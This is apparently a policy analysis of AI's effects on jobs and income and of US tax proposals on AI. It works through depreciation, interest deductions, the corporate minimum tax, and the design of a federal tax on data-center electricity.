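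*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes a model with three possible outcomes. In the first, companies do not adopt AI. In the second, they adopt some, productivity more than triples, and employment eventually falls by 23%, with half of that loss in the first five years. In the third, AI keeps improving without limit, the economy keeps growing, and employment hardly changes. Plausible changes to the model's assumptions can make it unclear which outcome would follow. The 23% figure is therefore more useful for planning, as an estimate of how severe a bad case could be, than for prediction.

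Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". In late May 2026, Altman told a conference held by an Australian bank that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely and that AI's effect so far had been smaller than expected, according to Roll Call. His company faces calls for taxes and regulation, so he has a reason to sound reassuring, but his remark fits the studies above.

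The older research is weaker evidence about the future. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks companies use AI as a scapegoat for downsizing, said AI was not good enough until December 2025 to do any of the jobs they were cutting. If he is right, that research is somewhat less reassuring, since a study that ends in 2025 would mostly cover a period when AI could not yet replace many people. Fairlie and Wu similarly suggest that 2026 may be the first year when workplace use is wide enough to detect an effect on graduates.

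The most recent signs conflict. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the labor economist Guy Berger saw mounting evidence in September 2026 that the job market's recovery had regained momentum. By late November, Irwin and Brown described policymakers as having to consider a future in which AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. New kinds of work may also appear later than job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) looked for job gains at newly opened workplaces and, in one comparison of industries, found extra gains equal to 5.69% of 2019 employment. The standard error was 5.72 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero.

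### Founders are richer, but workers' share of income has not clearly fallen

AI founders' fortunes are very large, though much of the $700 billion that Amodei attributed to Elon Musk comes from cars and rockets. In a 2026 headline, Fortune put the wealth of TikTok's founder at $105 billion, up by $92 billion since 2019, and credited AI. He is the richest person in Asia, and a US wealth tax presumably wouldn't reach him. Control of a company can be more concentrated than its ownership, which bears on Amodei's worry about political power. According to another Fortune headline, Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes.

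These fortunes consist largely of shares, and a share price reflects the profits that investors expect. If AI earns less than they expect, much of the wealth will disappear even without a tax. The figures are good evidence of who will gain if AI succeeds, but not that the owners have already collected the gains.

The usual measure of how income is split is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu says it has stayed around 70% of net income since 1940, which leaves about 30% for owners of capital. "Net" means after subtracting the cost of worn-out equipment and taxes on production. The choice between net and gross income matters for AI because data centers are full of chips that must be replaced regularly. A gross measure counts the money spent replacing them as income to capital, so it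 shows a lower labor share.

Muresianu's figure is a reasonable answer to the claim that technology always takes income from workers, but it is a poor test of Warren's claim. Because it is an average over 80 years, it is little guide to the last two. National income also excludes capital gains, so a founder's shares could rise by $100 billion without changing the labor share. And the labor share counts an executive's salary and a cleaner's wages alike, so inequality among workers can grow while that share stays the same.

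There is some evidence of that last problem. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on top earners. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

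That would hurt the people affected, but it is only about 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy and would barely change the labor share. It also conflicts with the ADP study, in which employers adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than changing base pay. Until someone resolves that disagreement, a legislator can say that AI has enriched founders, but not that it has already moved a large share of income from workers to owners.

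### Whether to wait for better evidence

Bunn and Muresianu accept that major disruption is possible, but they object to redesigning the tax code around "pure speculation" about the labor market. They think good tax policy means simple rules, low rates, broad bases and no penalty for investment. They argue that these principles stayed the same after the personal computer arrived and should also apply to AI.

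The labor market already absorbs a lot of change. In 2025 there were about 63 million hires in the United States and about 63 million separations, which include quits and retirements as well as layoffs. These totals put layoff announcements in perspective, but they can also make a problem look small. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which built up over several years, equal only 2.4% of one year's hires. Total hiring is also a poor guide to whether a 23-year-old programmer can find a first job.

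They also argue that saving labor could lead to more leisure rather than unemployment, such as a four-day week at the same pay in some industries. That could happen, but employers would have to agree to it. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that workers get better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful, Irwin and Brown reported. If AI weakens demand for workers, workers will have less power to ask for a shorter week.

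Another reason comes from history. Early in the Industrial Revolution, the federal government relied on tariffs and excise taxes because it was easier to collect money at ports and distilleries than from every person and business. Technology later made broad income taxes practical. A tax on AI computing or tokens would be a step back toward narrow taxes, and it would penalize companies for adopting new tools. Bunn and Muresianu would rely on existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains, which will bring in more revenue if AI makes money. This is a good argument against an excise tax, but it is less convincing against a wealth tax, which would reach shares that founders never sell.

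Muresianu adds that if AI raises productivity, it should also raise tax revenue and reduce deficits. He cautions that the Congressional Budget Office already assumes productivity growth of 1.5–1.7% a year, and that AI may do no more than make that forecast come true. His argument depends on workers keeping roughly their usual share of income. If wages shrank and the gains went into unsold stock, the economy could grow faster than tax revenue.

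Those who want to act early point out that a new tax takes years to set up. Congress has to pass it, the Treasury has to define what it covers, and companies need meters and accounts that fit the rules. In the San Francisco Fed's bad case, more than a tenth of employment would disappear within five years. If Congress waited for proof, it might still be arguing over definitions when people needed the money. Representative Casar, writing in The American Prospect, wants an immediate commitment that AI will not leave the country with higher unemployment, starting with a tax and a jobs program.

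They can also argue that a tax tied to AI is a low-risk precaution because it will raise little if AI changes little, but this is only partly true of Warren's electricity tax. A data center owes the same amount whether its software replaces a thousand people or none, so the tax could be heavy during an investment bubble that barely affected jobs. If chips became more efficient, AI could replace more people while the tax collected less. Taxes on profits and capital gains follow AI's financial success more closely. Casar also wants his tax to slow job losses, and a tax high enough to do that would do some harm if the losses never came.

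The larger difficulty is that a tax tied to AI would leave Warren's health and education programs short of money if AI's effects turned out to be modest. The tax works best as a precaution when the spending also rises and falls with the damage from AI, as unemployment insurance does with job losses.

As a compromise, Congress could set up the reporting rules now and let the tax rate rise only if the job market worsens. The overall unemployment rate, the obvious trigger, could stay low while young people in exposed occupations fell further behind. How long unemployed people take to find work would be a better warning sign, although both measures also respond to ordinary recessions.

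### Measures that make sense in either case

Warren and the Tax Foundation agree on more than the Fortune headline suggests. Bunn and Muresianu warn against benefits reserved for people who lose jobs to AI, citing Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers hurt by trade. Few eligible people used it, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Proving that AI caused one would be at least as hard. This is a reason to strengthen unemployment insurance for everyone, as Warren proposes, rather than create a separate program for workers displaced by AI, as Wyden suggests.

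Warren wants more money for unemployment insurance, while Muresianu wants to reduce or end experience rating, under which employers that lay off more people pay a higher unemployment tax. He says this system makes employers wary of hiring, especially people who are changing careers. His proposal fits the evidence fairly well, since the current problem is mostly weak hiring, but it would also make layoffs cheaper for employers. Neither change would help new graduates much, because they usually haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

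Training would reach more of them. Muresianu would raise the cap on what companies can deduct for training workers, and Warren wants free education and apprenticeships. An apprenticeship helps whether AI or interest rates eliminated the entry-level job, as long as it leads to work employers still need people to do. Sperling would create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where there is already unmet need. The case for those jobs doesn't depend on AI either, but a permanent jobs guarantee is a much bigger commitment than a program that grows when hiring is weak.

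Bunn and Muresianu oppose giving data centers tax breaks that other businesses don't get. Warren, who wants to close corporate loopholes, could support that without waiting for another employment study. Muresianu would also introduce a value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption, to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. It would keep raising money if wages fell, but lower-income households would pay a larger share of their income because they spend more of what they earn. Warren is unlikely to accept that unless the revenue clearly went back to those households.

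## Checking whether the tax code favors equipment over workers

Warren is right that companies pay a tax on wages that they don't pay on equipment. But the corporate income tax now treats the two about equally, because a company can deduct the full cost of either right away. Equipment's remaining advantage comes from payroll taxes, borrowing, and the low taxes that many owners and lenders pay. Some of Warren's remedies would raise money without changing any of these.

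### What $100,000 costs after tax

Suppose a profitable company can spend $100,000 on a year's salary or on servers. If it hires, the employer's 7.65% payroll tax adds $7,650. The company deducts both the salary and the payroll tax, which saves it $22,607 at the 21% corporate rate.

If the company buys servers, it can use bonus depreciation, which lets it deduct some or all of the cost of equipment in the year it puts the equipment to use. The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently set the deductible share at 100%, so the company saves $21,000 in tax in the first year.

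Without bonus depreciation, it would deduct the servers over six tax years: $20,000, $32,000, $19,200, $11,520, $11,520 and $5,760. The tax savings would still add up to $21,000, but most would come later. At 5% interest, they would be worth $19,285 today.

| What the company buys | Cost before income tax | Value of the deduction | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, including payroll tax | $107,650 | $22,607 | $85,043 |
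| Servers, with 100% bonus depreciation | $100,000 | $21,000 | $79,000 |
| Servers, without bonus depreciation | $100,000 | $19,285 | $80,715 |
| A subscription to another company's AI | $100,000 | $21,000 | $79,000 |

The worker costs $6,043 more than the servers, and all of that gap comes from payroll tax. Ending bonus depreciation would close $1,715 of it, or a little over a quarter. At a 2% interest rate, it would close only $726.

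The last row matters for Warren's argument because a call center that replaces staff with a chatbot usually rents the software. It can deduct the fee at once, whatever Congress does about depreciation. A slower write-off for the AI provider would affect the call center only if the provider raised its prices. Warren's phrase "tax break for buying equipment" therefore describes the companies that build data centers better than it describes most companies that might cut staff.

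### Borrowing turns equal treatment into a subsidy

When a company deducts a cost in full, the government in effect pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds. Suppose the $100,000 of servers bring in $110,000 a year later. The company put in $79,000 after tax and keeps $86,900, a return of 10%, the same as it would have earned with no tax.

That holds if the company uses its own money. If it borrows, it also deducts the interest, even though it has already deducted the whole cost of the servers. Lenders are supposed to pay tax on that interest, but much of it goes to retirement accounts and other lenders that owe little or no tax on it.

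Economists combine these effects in a marginal effective tax rate, which measures the share of a new investment's lifetime return that goes to tax. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) gives the formula as (ρ − s) / ρ, where ρ is the return a project must earn before tax and s is the return savers must receive after tax. If savers must receive 5% and the project must earn 6.25% to provide it, the rate is 20%.

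The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates tax rates on new corporate investment under the 2025 law. The rate on equipment is 9.3% if shareholders fund it and −21.2% if lenders do. At −21.2%, a project that earns only 4.1% before tax can still give savers a 5% return after tax. With the usual mix of about one-third debt, the rate on equipment is 3.3%, down from 10.8% before the law passed. The rate on commercial buildings is 22.1% because companies must still deduct their cost over decades, so the servers in a data center are taxed much more lightly than an ordinary commercial building.

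In the same model, software and the training a company gives its own workers both face a rate of 1.8%, because companies can deduct the cost of either immediately. This is good evidence that the corporate tax doesn't favor either one.

The 2025 law also loosened the limit on interest deductions. Companies can deduct interest up to 30% of their earnings, and the law now measures those earnings before subtracting depreciation. For a data-center company with $10 billion in earnings before depreciation and $6 billion in depreciation, the limit rises from $1.2 billion to $3 billion. Warren wants more scrutiny of the private credit behind many AI deals, but she doesn't mention that the tax code rewards this borrowing.

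### How heavily the country taxes labor and capital

Most versions of Warren's claim draw on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), in which Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that labor was taxed at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%. They estimated the rate on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous write-offs explained about half of the decline up to 2017.

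Most of the 25.5% comes from the 15.3% payroll tax, counting both the worker's and the employer's halves, and an average income tax of about 10%. The higher figure adds 8 points because people who find work receive less in government benefits. The capital figure includes taxes on shareholders and lenders as well as on companies.

In their model, a company gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Taxes affect that choice only when the two costs are close, and a small tax advantage for the machine can then displace a worker while adding very little to output. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses self-checkout machines as an example, but objects that the estimates ignore the other work cashiers could do.

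Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by 4% but workers' share of income by only 0.78 percentage points. So even in a model favorable to Warren's argument, fixing the tax code would do little to reverse the concentration of income.

Two economists who commented on the paper when it appeared questioned its assumption about how strongly investors respond to taxes. Eric Zwick pointed out that the paper assumes the supply of capital is slightly less responsive than the supply of labor, while one study of bonus depreciation found capital to be about ten or more times as responsive as the paper assumes. Lawrence Katz worried that money can leave the country more easily than workers can. If they are right, the best tax on capital would be lower than 27%. In the paper's own tests, the gains also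 fell by about half under the assumption that capital markets work as imperfectly as labor markets.

These objections concern what the rates should be. The estimate that equipment faces a low rate has held up well. The Congressional Research Service's 3.3% comes from a different model and is in the same range as the earlier 5%.

### Why Cato and ITEP reach opposite conclusions

Adam Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) that immediate deduction of equipment is "equal treatment" because companies have always deducted wages in the year they pay them. He attributes the low rate on equipment largely to a failure to account for timing, since a company that deducts more today will deduct less later.

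He concedes that the employer's payroll tax is a real difference, but notes that economists generally think workers bear most of it through lower pay. If Congress abolished the tax, the worker in the example might eventually earn nearly $107,650, and the employer would save little. That would weaken Warren's claim that the tax pushes companies to replace people, though workers would still pay more tax. Wages also take time to adjust, so a change in the tax could affect a company's choices for a while.

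Michel adds that labor and capital face similar top federal rates. The top rate on wages is 40.8%. The combined top rate on corporate profits is about 40%, because a company pays 21% and a shareholder then pays up to 23.8% on what is left. In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026), written for The Washington Post, Michel puts average rates on both labor and capital at close to half the top rate. He cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax on labor is 17%.

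Michel is right about bonus depreciation on its own, but the timing argument doesn't explain away the low tax rates on equipment. The Congressional Research Service counts both the early deductions and the later taxes, and still estimates a rate of 3.3%. Michel's comparison of top rates also assumes that a shareholder pays tax on the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues found that US households directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, and assumed that the rest were in funds and accounts that owed no further tax. Michel also says little about debt, where the subsidy is largest.

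Deducting equipment sooner is also worth more to a company whose spending on it keeps growing. If spending on servers rises by 20% a year, each year's deductions under the old six-year schedule would equal only about 75% of that year's spending, compared with 100% under full deduction. On $10 billion of servers, the difference postpones about $535 million in tax, and the company can keep postponing it for as long as its spending grows at that pace.

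The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, agrees with Warren. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $50,000 a year for ten years. The company deducts the full cost of the machine at once but must deduct the wages over ten years, which they say "tilts the scales" toward the machine.

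The example is misleading if the company pays cash. The company pays for the machine upfront and for wages each year, and in both cases it can deduct the cost when it pays, saving 21% of that cost in tax. ITEP's case is much stronger if the company borrows. On a ten-year loan at 5%, repaid in equal installments of $50,000 plus interest, the company would pay $137,500 in interest, and deducting that interest would save up to another $28,875 in tax. The comparison leaves out payroll tax, even though it is the simplest evidence for ITEP's side.

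The two sides disagree about what a fair tax system should do. ITEP wants companies to deduct the cost of equipment as it wears out, as they do in their accounts. That would tax the ordinary return on an investment at about 21% within the company, closer to the total tax on wages. Michel thinks the government should tax only unusually high profits and leave the ordinary return untaxed, because people save out of wages that it has already taxed. A legislator can't settle this with better data, but should know that each side means something different by "neutral".

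### What happened to jobs when write-offs became more generous

Warren says the tax code encourages companies "to fire people and replace them with AI". Earlier expansions of bonus depreciation are a partial test of this claim, and they did not generally reduce employment. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research comparing counties that stood to gain more from the tax break with counties that stood to gain less. In the counties that stood to gain more, investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2% relative to the others, while wages didn't change.

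Zwick's research found that companies buying more equipment because of the break also spent more on wages. But he cites another study in which such companies employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. A tax break can therefore raise total employment while hurting some of the people Warren wants to protect. All of this research predates generative AI, which may replace workers more readily than trucks and machine tools did.

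The latest change probably has a small effect too. The 2025 write-off rules lowered the cost of using corporate equipment by only 2.5% compared with the old rules, because most of that cost is wear and tear rather than tax. The Congressional Research Service expects the law to raise business investment by about 1.3%. Companies are spending heavily on data centers mainly because they expect AI to make money.

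### Why a higher corporate rate would not level the field

Warren proposes to "level the playing field" by raising taxes on corporations and capital gains. If Congress raised the corporate rate to 28%, the worker in the example would cost $77,508 after tax and the servers $72,000. Both would cost less because the deductions would be worth more, but the worker would still cost 7.65% more than the servers.

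For companies that borrow, a higher corporate tax rate would increase the tax code's bias toward equipment by making the interest deduction worth more. It would still raise money from very profitable companies, which may be reason enough to support it. A higher capital gains tax would do more to reduce the bias, because it would tax shareholders who finance equipment, though only those who owe the tax.

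Congress could also address the difference directly by no longer letting companies deduct interest on equipment they have already written off in full. Wamhoff and colleagues want sharp limits on interest deductions, and they note that many supporters of immediate write-offs agree that combining the two can create a serious tax shelter.

Congress could also cut payroll taxes, at least for lower-paid workers. Acemoglu and colleagues found that lower taxes on labor would have raised employment much more than the capital tax cuts of 2000–2018 did. Michel would cut both payroll taxes and spending. The obstacle is the lost revenue, since payroll taxes make up 24.8% of all federal, state and local revenue, according to the Tax Foundation. Warren doesn't propose a cut, although payroll tax is half of her complaint.

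### How the minimum tax lets the same write-offs through

The corporate minimum tax applies to companies whose profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years. Each year a company works out what it owes as follows:

1. It starts with the profit it reports to shareholders.
2. It adjusts that figure under rules set out in the law.
3. It takes 15% of the result, less a credit for certain foreign taxes.
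4. If this is more than its regular tax, it pays the difference. It can use that payment to reduce its regular tax in later years.

Bonus depreciation reduces the minimum tax because, in the second step, the company replaces the depreciation in its accounts with the faster depreciation on its tax return.

Suppose a company with no older equipment earns $20 billion before depreciation and buys $12 billion of servers. In its accounts, it spreads the cost over six years, so it deducts $2 billion this year and reports an $18 billion profit to shareholders. On its tax return, it deducts the full $12 billion, which leaves $8 billion of taxable profit and a regular tax of $1.68 billion. The law also lets it deduct the full $12 billion when calculating the 15% minimum tax. Its minimum tax is therefore 15% of $8 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is less than its regular tax, so it owes nothing extra.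 If the minimum tax applied to the $18 billion it reported, it would be $2.7 billion, and the company would owe another $1.02 billion.

Companies can also use the research credit and other business credits to offset about three-quarters of the tax they owe. With enough credits, this company would pay about $420 million, or 2.3% of the profit it reported.

Congress wrote the depreciation rule into the original 2022 law, so when it restored 100% bonus depreciation in 2025, it weakened the minimum tax for companies that buy a lot of equipment. It also gave oil and gas companies their own exception. That September, lawmakers complained in a letter to the Treasury that the administration, having failed to repeal the tax, was trying to erode it further (U.S. Senate, 2025).

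The law gives the Treasury considerable power to do that by letting it adjust how companies calculate their profit. In June 2025 the Treasury made it easier for companies to show that they are too small to owe the tax. In September it let companies leave unrealized gains on cryptocurrency out of the calculation. A later administration could reverse such guidance without Congress, but companies could then lobby to change it back.

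Warren's promise to "strengthen" the tax could mean several things, and they would affect the example company very differently:

- Requiring the company to use the depreciation in its accounts would raise $1.02 billion. It might recover some of that in later years, so this too is partly a change in timing.

- Limiting credits so that they could not reduce the bill at all would raise up to $1.26 billion.

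- Raising the rate from 15% to 21% would raise nothing, because 21% of $8 billion is what the company already owes in regular tax.

- Lowering the $1 billion threshold would bring in smaller companies but wouldn't change what the largest technology companies pay.

A drafter who wants to reach data centers should start with the first two, because companies with large enough write-offs could avoid paying more if only the rate went up.

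### Warner's plan to slow the write-off for data centers

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act in July 2026 (S. 5054, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). The bill would deny bonus depreciation for property in a data center that uses at least 20% of its capacity to develop or run AI. Companies could keep the full write-off if the building earned a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a green-building certification scheme. Ron Wyden's white paper for the Senate Finance Committee (2026) also proposes ending the write-off for new data centers.

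In an August Tax Foundation paper, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson argued that the bill draws arbitrary lines between investments, doesn't explain how to measure the 20%, and could push investment overseas. The lack of a measurement method is a serious gap, since a company could get different answers by counting servers, electricity or hours of use.

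Their main objection is that the bill would mostly collect the same tax sooner. They estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, starting with $6.9 billion in 2027. By 2034 it would lose money, because companies would still be taking deductions that they could have used up years earlier without the bill. Allowing for a slightly smaller economy, they put the total at $18.2 billion. The bill would reduce long-run output by less than 0.05%, which doesn't fit well with a headline that says the proposals "threaten" American AI investment.

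The estimate is very uncertain and may be too low. Lautz and colleagues tested different assumptions about how many data centers would pass the 20% test or earn an exemption, and their estimates ranged from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion. But all three of their scenarios imply about $144 billion of data-center equipment in 2027, while they quote a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few hyperscalers, the very large companies that build the most data centers, will invest $581 billion in 2026. Some of that investment will pay for buildings, other business lines and sites abroad, but the difference between the two figures is large enough to need explaining.

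The decline in revenue also depends on the assumption that the AI boom fades after 2030. If spending kept growing quickly, the bill would raise money for longer, but it still wouldn't be a dependable way to pay for a permanent program. A company could also exempt itself by certifying its buildings, which might save some energy but wouldn't help workers.

There is still a reasonable argument for the plan. If companies would build most of these data centers anyway, the faster write-off gives them money without changing much of what they build. Michel would respond that Congress should treat all equipment alike and instead end true subsidies, including state property-tax breaks for data centers and federal grants for chipmaking. Those cuts would save money permanently, while Warner's plan would mainly bring tax payments forward.

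### What Warren asked the four companies

On September 27, 2026, Warren and Senators Tina Smith of Minnesota and Jeff Merkley of Oregon wrote to the chief executives of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. The letters asked each company what deductions it had claimed for AI and data centers under the 2025 law and how it had lobbied before the law passed (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*).

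In the clearest example, Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, although its profit barely changed. Its capital spending reached $72 billion, and the senators said much of that might have been immediately deductible. But the law also restored immediate deductions for research, so bonus depreciation may explain only part of the drop.

Warren has published estimates for the other three. The law's tax breaks in 2026 will be worth $17.9 billion to Alphabet, $16 billion to Amazon and $12.5 billion to Microsoft, according to Engadget's *Big Tech's tax breaks could have covered benefits for millions of Americans*. She compared these sums with the cost of food aid and health coverage. The comparison works for one year's cash but overstates what Congress could spend permanently, because the companies will owe some of the tax later. In a letter to the Joint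 Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, Warren (2025) cited the committee's estimate of $362.7 billion over ten years for permanent bonus depreciation across all industries.

To show how much of the saving is permanent, the companies would need to disclose what they would have deducted under the old schedule, how much of the equipment they bought with borrowed money, and which credits they claimed, as well as their actual deductions.

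In a separate dispute, seven Senate Democrats asked Meta in October to explain $6.6 billion in research credits for AI data centers (Ehsan, 2026, *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion*). Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, described the inquiry as part of Congress's response to a voter backlash against AI construction. Meta says the facilities require real experimentation (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*).

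The research credit may be a better target than bonus depreciation. A credit reduces tax dollar for dollar and the company never pays it back, so $6.6 billion in credits saves as much as $31 billion in extra deductions would at the 21% rate. Some of Meta's work on new kinds of data center may well be research. But if ordinary construction also qualifies, Congress is paying for part of a building boom with a credit meant for research. It could stop that by tightening the definition of research, without changing how any other company writes off its equipment.

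## Setting the base, rate and threshold of a tax on data-center electricity

The simplest workable version of Warren's data-center tax would charge a fixed amount per kilowatt-hour of electricity a data center uses, whatever the source, and collect most of the money through power bills. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, it would raise about $3 billion in 2026. Warren also wants bigger data centers to pay more. They would already owe more in total under a flat rate because they use more electricity, while a rate that rises with size would encourage companies to split one site into several.

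### What others have tried

Virginia is the world's largest hub for data centers, and on July 1, 2026 it began charging them 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls this the first tax of its kind. It came out of a fight over data centers' sales-tax exemption, which the state Senate had voted to end early. In late June, lawmakers agreed to keep the exemption through 2035 and to tax electricity for two years, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026).

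Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to the companies in proportion to what each paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centers reach that cap when they use 54.5 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). If they used 80 terawatt-hours, the refunds would cut the effective rate to 0.75 cents. A cap helps a state reassure an industry it wants to keep, but it would suit Warren's proposal poorly because revenue would stop rising as AI grew.

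The closest federal bill comes from Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour and divide the revenue equally among land conservation, affordable housing, hazardous-waste cleanup, highways and loan guarantees for energy projects. None of it would go to the programs Warren wants to fund. Salinas introduced the bill in August without cosponsors, and the House referred it to three committees, according to LegiScan's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026).

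An older precedent concerns cryptocurrency mining, in which companies run banks of computers to validate transactions. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a 30% tax on miners' electricity spending, which the White House (2023) expected to raise $3.5 billion over ten years. Fortune's *Plan for 30% tax on Bitcoin mining appears dead* (2023) reported that negotiators left the tax out of that year's debt-ceiling deal and that Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, called blocking it a victory. The administration proposed it again the next year, and the U.S. Treasury's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* estimated that it would raise $7.7 billion over ten years, but Congress never passed it.

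### Which buildings count

A tax based only on power use would cover many factories. The Ratepayer Protection Act's 100-megawatt test had the same problem, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

Salinas's bill applies to any facility that "primarily contains" equipment used to process, store or transmit digital information and that can draw more than one megawatt. Because it includes "transmit," this definition could cover telephone exchanges and the hubs that carry internet traffic. A hospital system with a two-megawatt server building would owe about $175,000 a year even if it never used AI. Virginia also uses a one-megawatt test, but it exempts buildings that mainly provide internet access or communications. Wyden's white paper for the Senate Finance Committee would exclude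 internet infrastructure as well as small IT departments that a business owns for its own use. A federal bill should probably include both exclusions.

Limiting the tax to AI would fit Warren's argument better, but nobody has a good way to do it. Warner's bill on write-offs, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), runs into this problem with its 20% test. One option is to count AI chips, but Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) note in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that servers without specialized chips can run less demanding AI models, and that graphics work uses some of the same chips as AI. A test based on what the software does would be more accurate, but the tax authority would have to rely on the company's own logs, and the mix of work in a building can change by the hour.

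An AI-only tax would also raise less. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expect AI servers to use 55% of data-center electricity in 2030, not counting cooling. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, taxing that portion would raise about $3.6 billion, compared with $6.5 billion from all data centers.

Taxing every large data center is the more practical choice, but people who stream films or store medical records would then help pay a tax that Warren justifies by AI's effects on workers.

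### Power from the grid and from on-site generators

About a third of planned data centers would generate their own power on site, mostly from gas, according to research by the firm Cleanview cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. If Congress taxed only purchased electricity and a third of data-center power was generated on site, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise over $2 billion less in 2030 than if it covered all data-center power.

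Virginia taxes both the electricity a data center buys from a utility and the electricity it generates itself. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), a utility adds the tax to the data center's bill as a separate line. A company that generates its own power files a monthly tax return and reports its usage every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks the figures with the utility regulator. Uptime Institute, which advises the data-center industry, notes that operators therefore can't avoid the tax by generating their own power.

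Rep. Salinas's office says her tax would also cover on-site power, and the bill's wording, electricity "used by" a data center, supports that. But the bill has no rules for measuring this power. A generator that never connects to the grid has no utility meter, so the law should require a certified meter between the generator and the building. Fuel purchases would provide a check on the meter's readings. If a plant turns 40% of the energy in its gas into electricity, gas containing a billion kilowatt-hours of energy should produce about 400 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and a much lower reading would justify an audit.

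The tax also needs a rule for backup generators. Most rarely run, so exempting them would be reasonable, but a company could then label its main generators "backup". Congress could limit the exemption to a small number of hours a year. Iowa already requires data centers to report how much fuel they use for backup power and how much electricity they buy, according to Carbon Direct's *Data centers and their energy use*.

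Warren's article refers to a tax on "energy", and a drafter should change that to "electricity". A bill before the U.S. Congress defines a data center's energy use as electricity plus all other energy consumed on site. That definition may be fine for a reporting requirement, but a tax based on it would charge the owner of the gas plant in the example for 2.5 kilowatt-hours of gas for every kilowatt-hour of electricity, and perhaps for the electricity too.

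### Who owes the tax

Salinas's bill places the tax "on each data center" without naming a person or company that must pay it. A data center's owner, operator and tenants may be different companies, and the Internal Revenue Service can't collect from a building, so a final version would have to specify who owes the tax.

Virginia's rule for who pays the tax is sensible to copy. Anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data center can be liable, but if several companies qualify, the one responsible for the utility account pays. If the power is self-supplied, the company responsible for generating it pays. The state can then collect from a fairly small number of accounts without working out who used which server.

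The cryptocurrency proposal would have taxed the company doing the mining, even if it rented the computers. The computers' owner would have had to work out how much electricity the mining company's share used. This is manageable when one customer rents whole machines for months, but it would be much harder for a cloud company that runs hundreds of customers' jobs on the same hardware in a day.

Virginia's rule could hurt landlords who promised tenants a fixed price for power before the tax existed. Wingfield, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, advises data-center operators to review their contracts for this reason. Congress could let landlords pass the tax on according to each tenant's metered use, whatever the lease says. It could also give companies a year or so to prepare, whereas Salinas's tax would start the day after the bill became law, before the Treasury had written any rules.

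### Cents per kilowatt-hour or a share of the power bill

The Biden administration chose a percentage of the electricity's cost, starting at 10% and rising to 30% in the third year. Wholesale power in the PJM region cost 11.45 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first half of 2026, so a 30% tax there would have come to about 3.4 cents, compared with 1.5 cents where power costs 5 cents. The advantage of a percentage over a flat charge is that it falls hardest on data centers where electricity is expensive, which is often where the grid is short of supply.

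But a tax set as a percentage of electricity costs is easier to avoid. A company that owns both the data center and the power plant can lower its tax by setting a low price for the electricity it sells itself. The U.S. Treasury planned to estimate electricity costs for off-grid cryptocurrency miners, but companies could have disputed those estimates every year.

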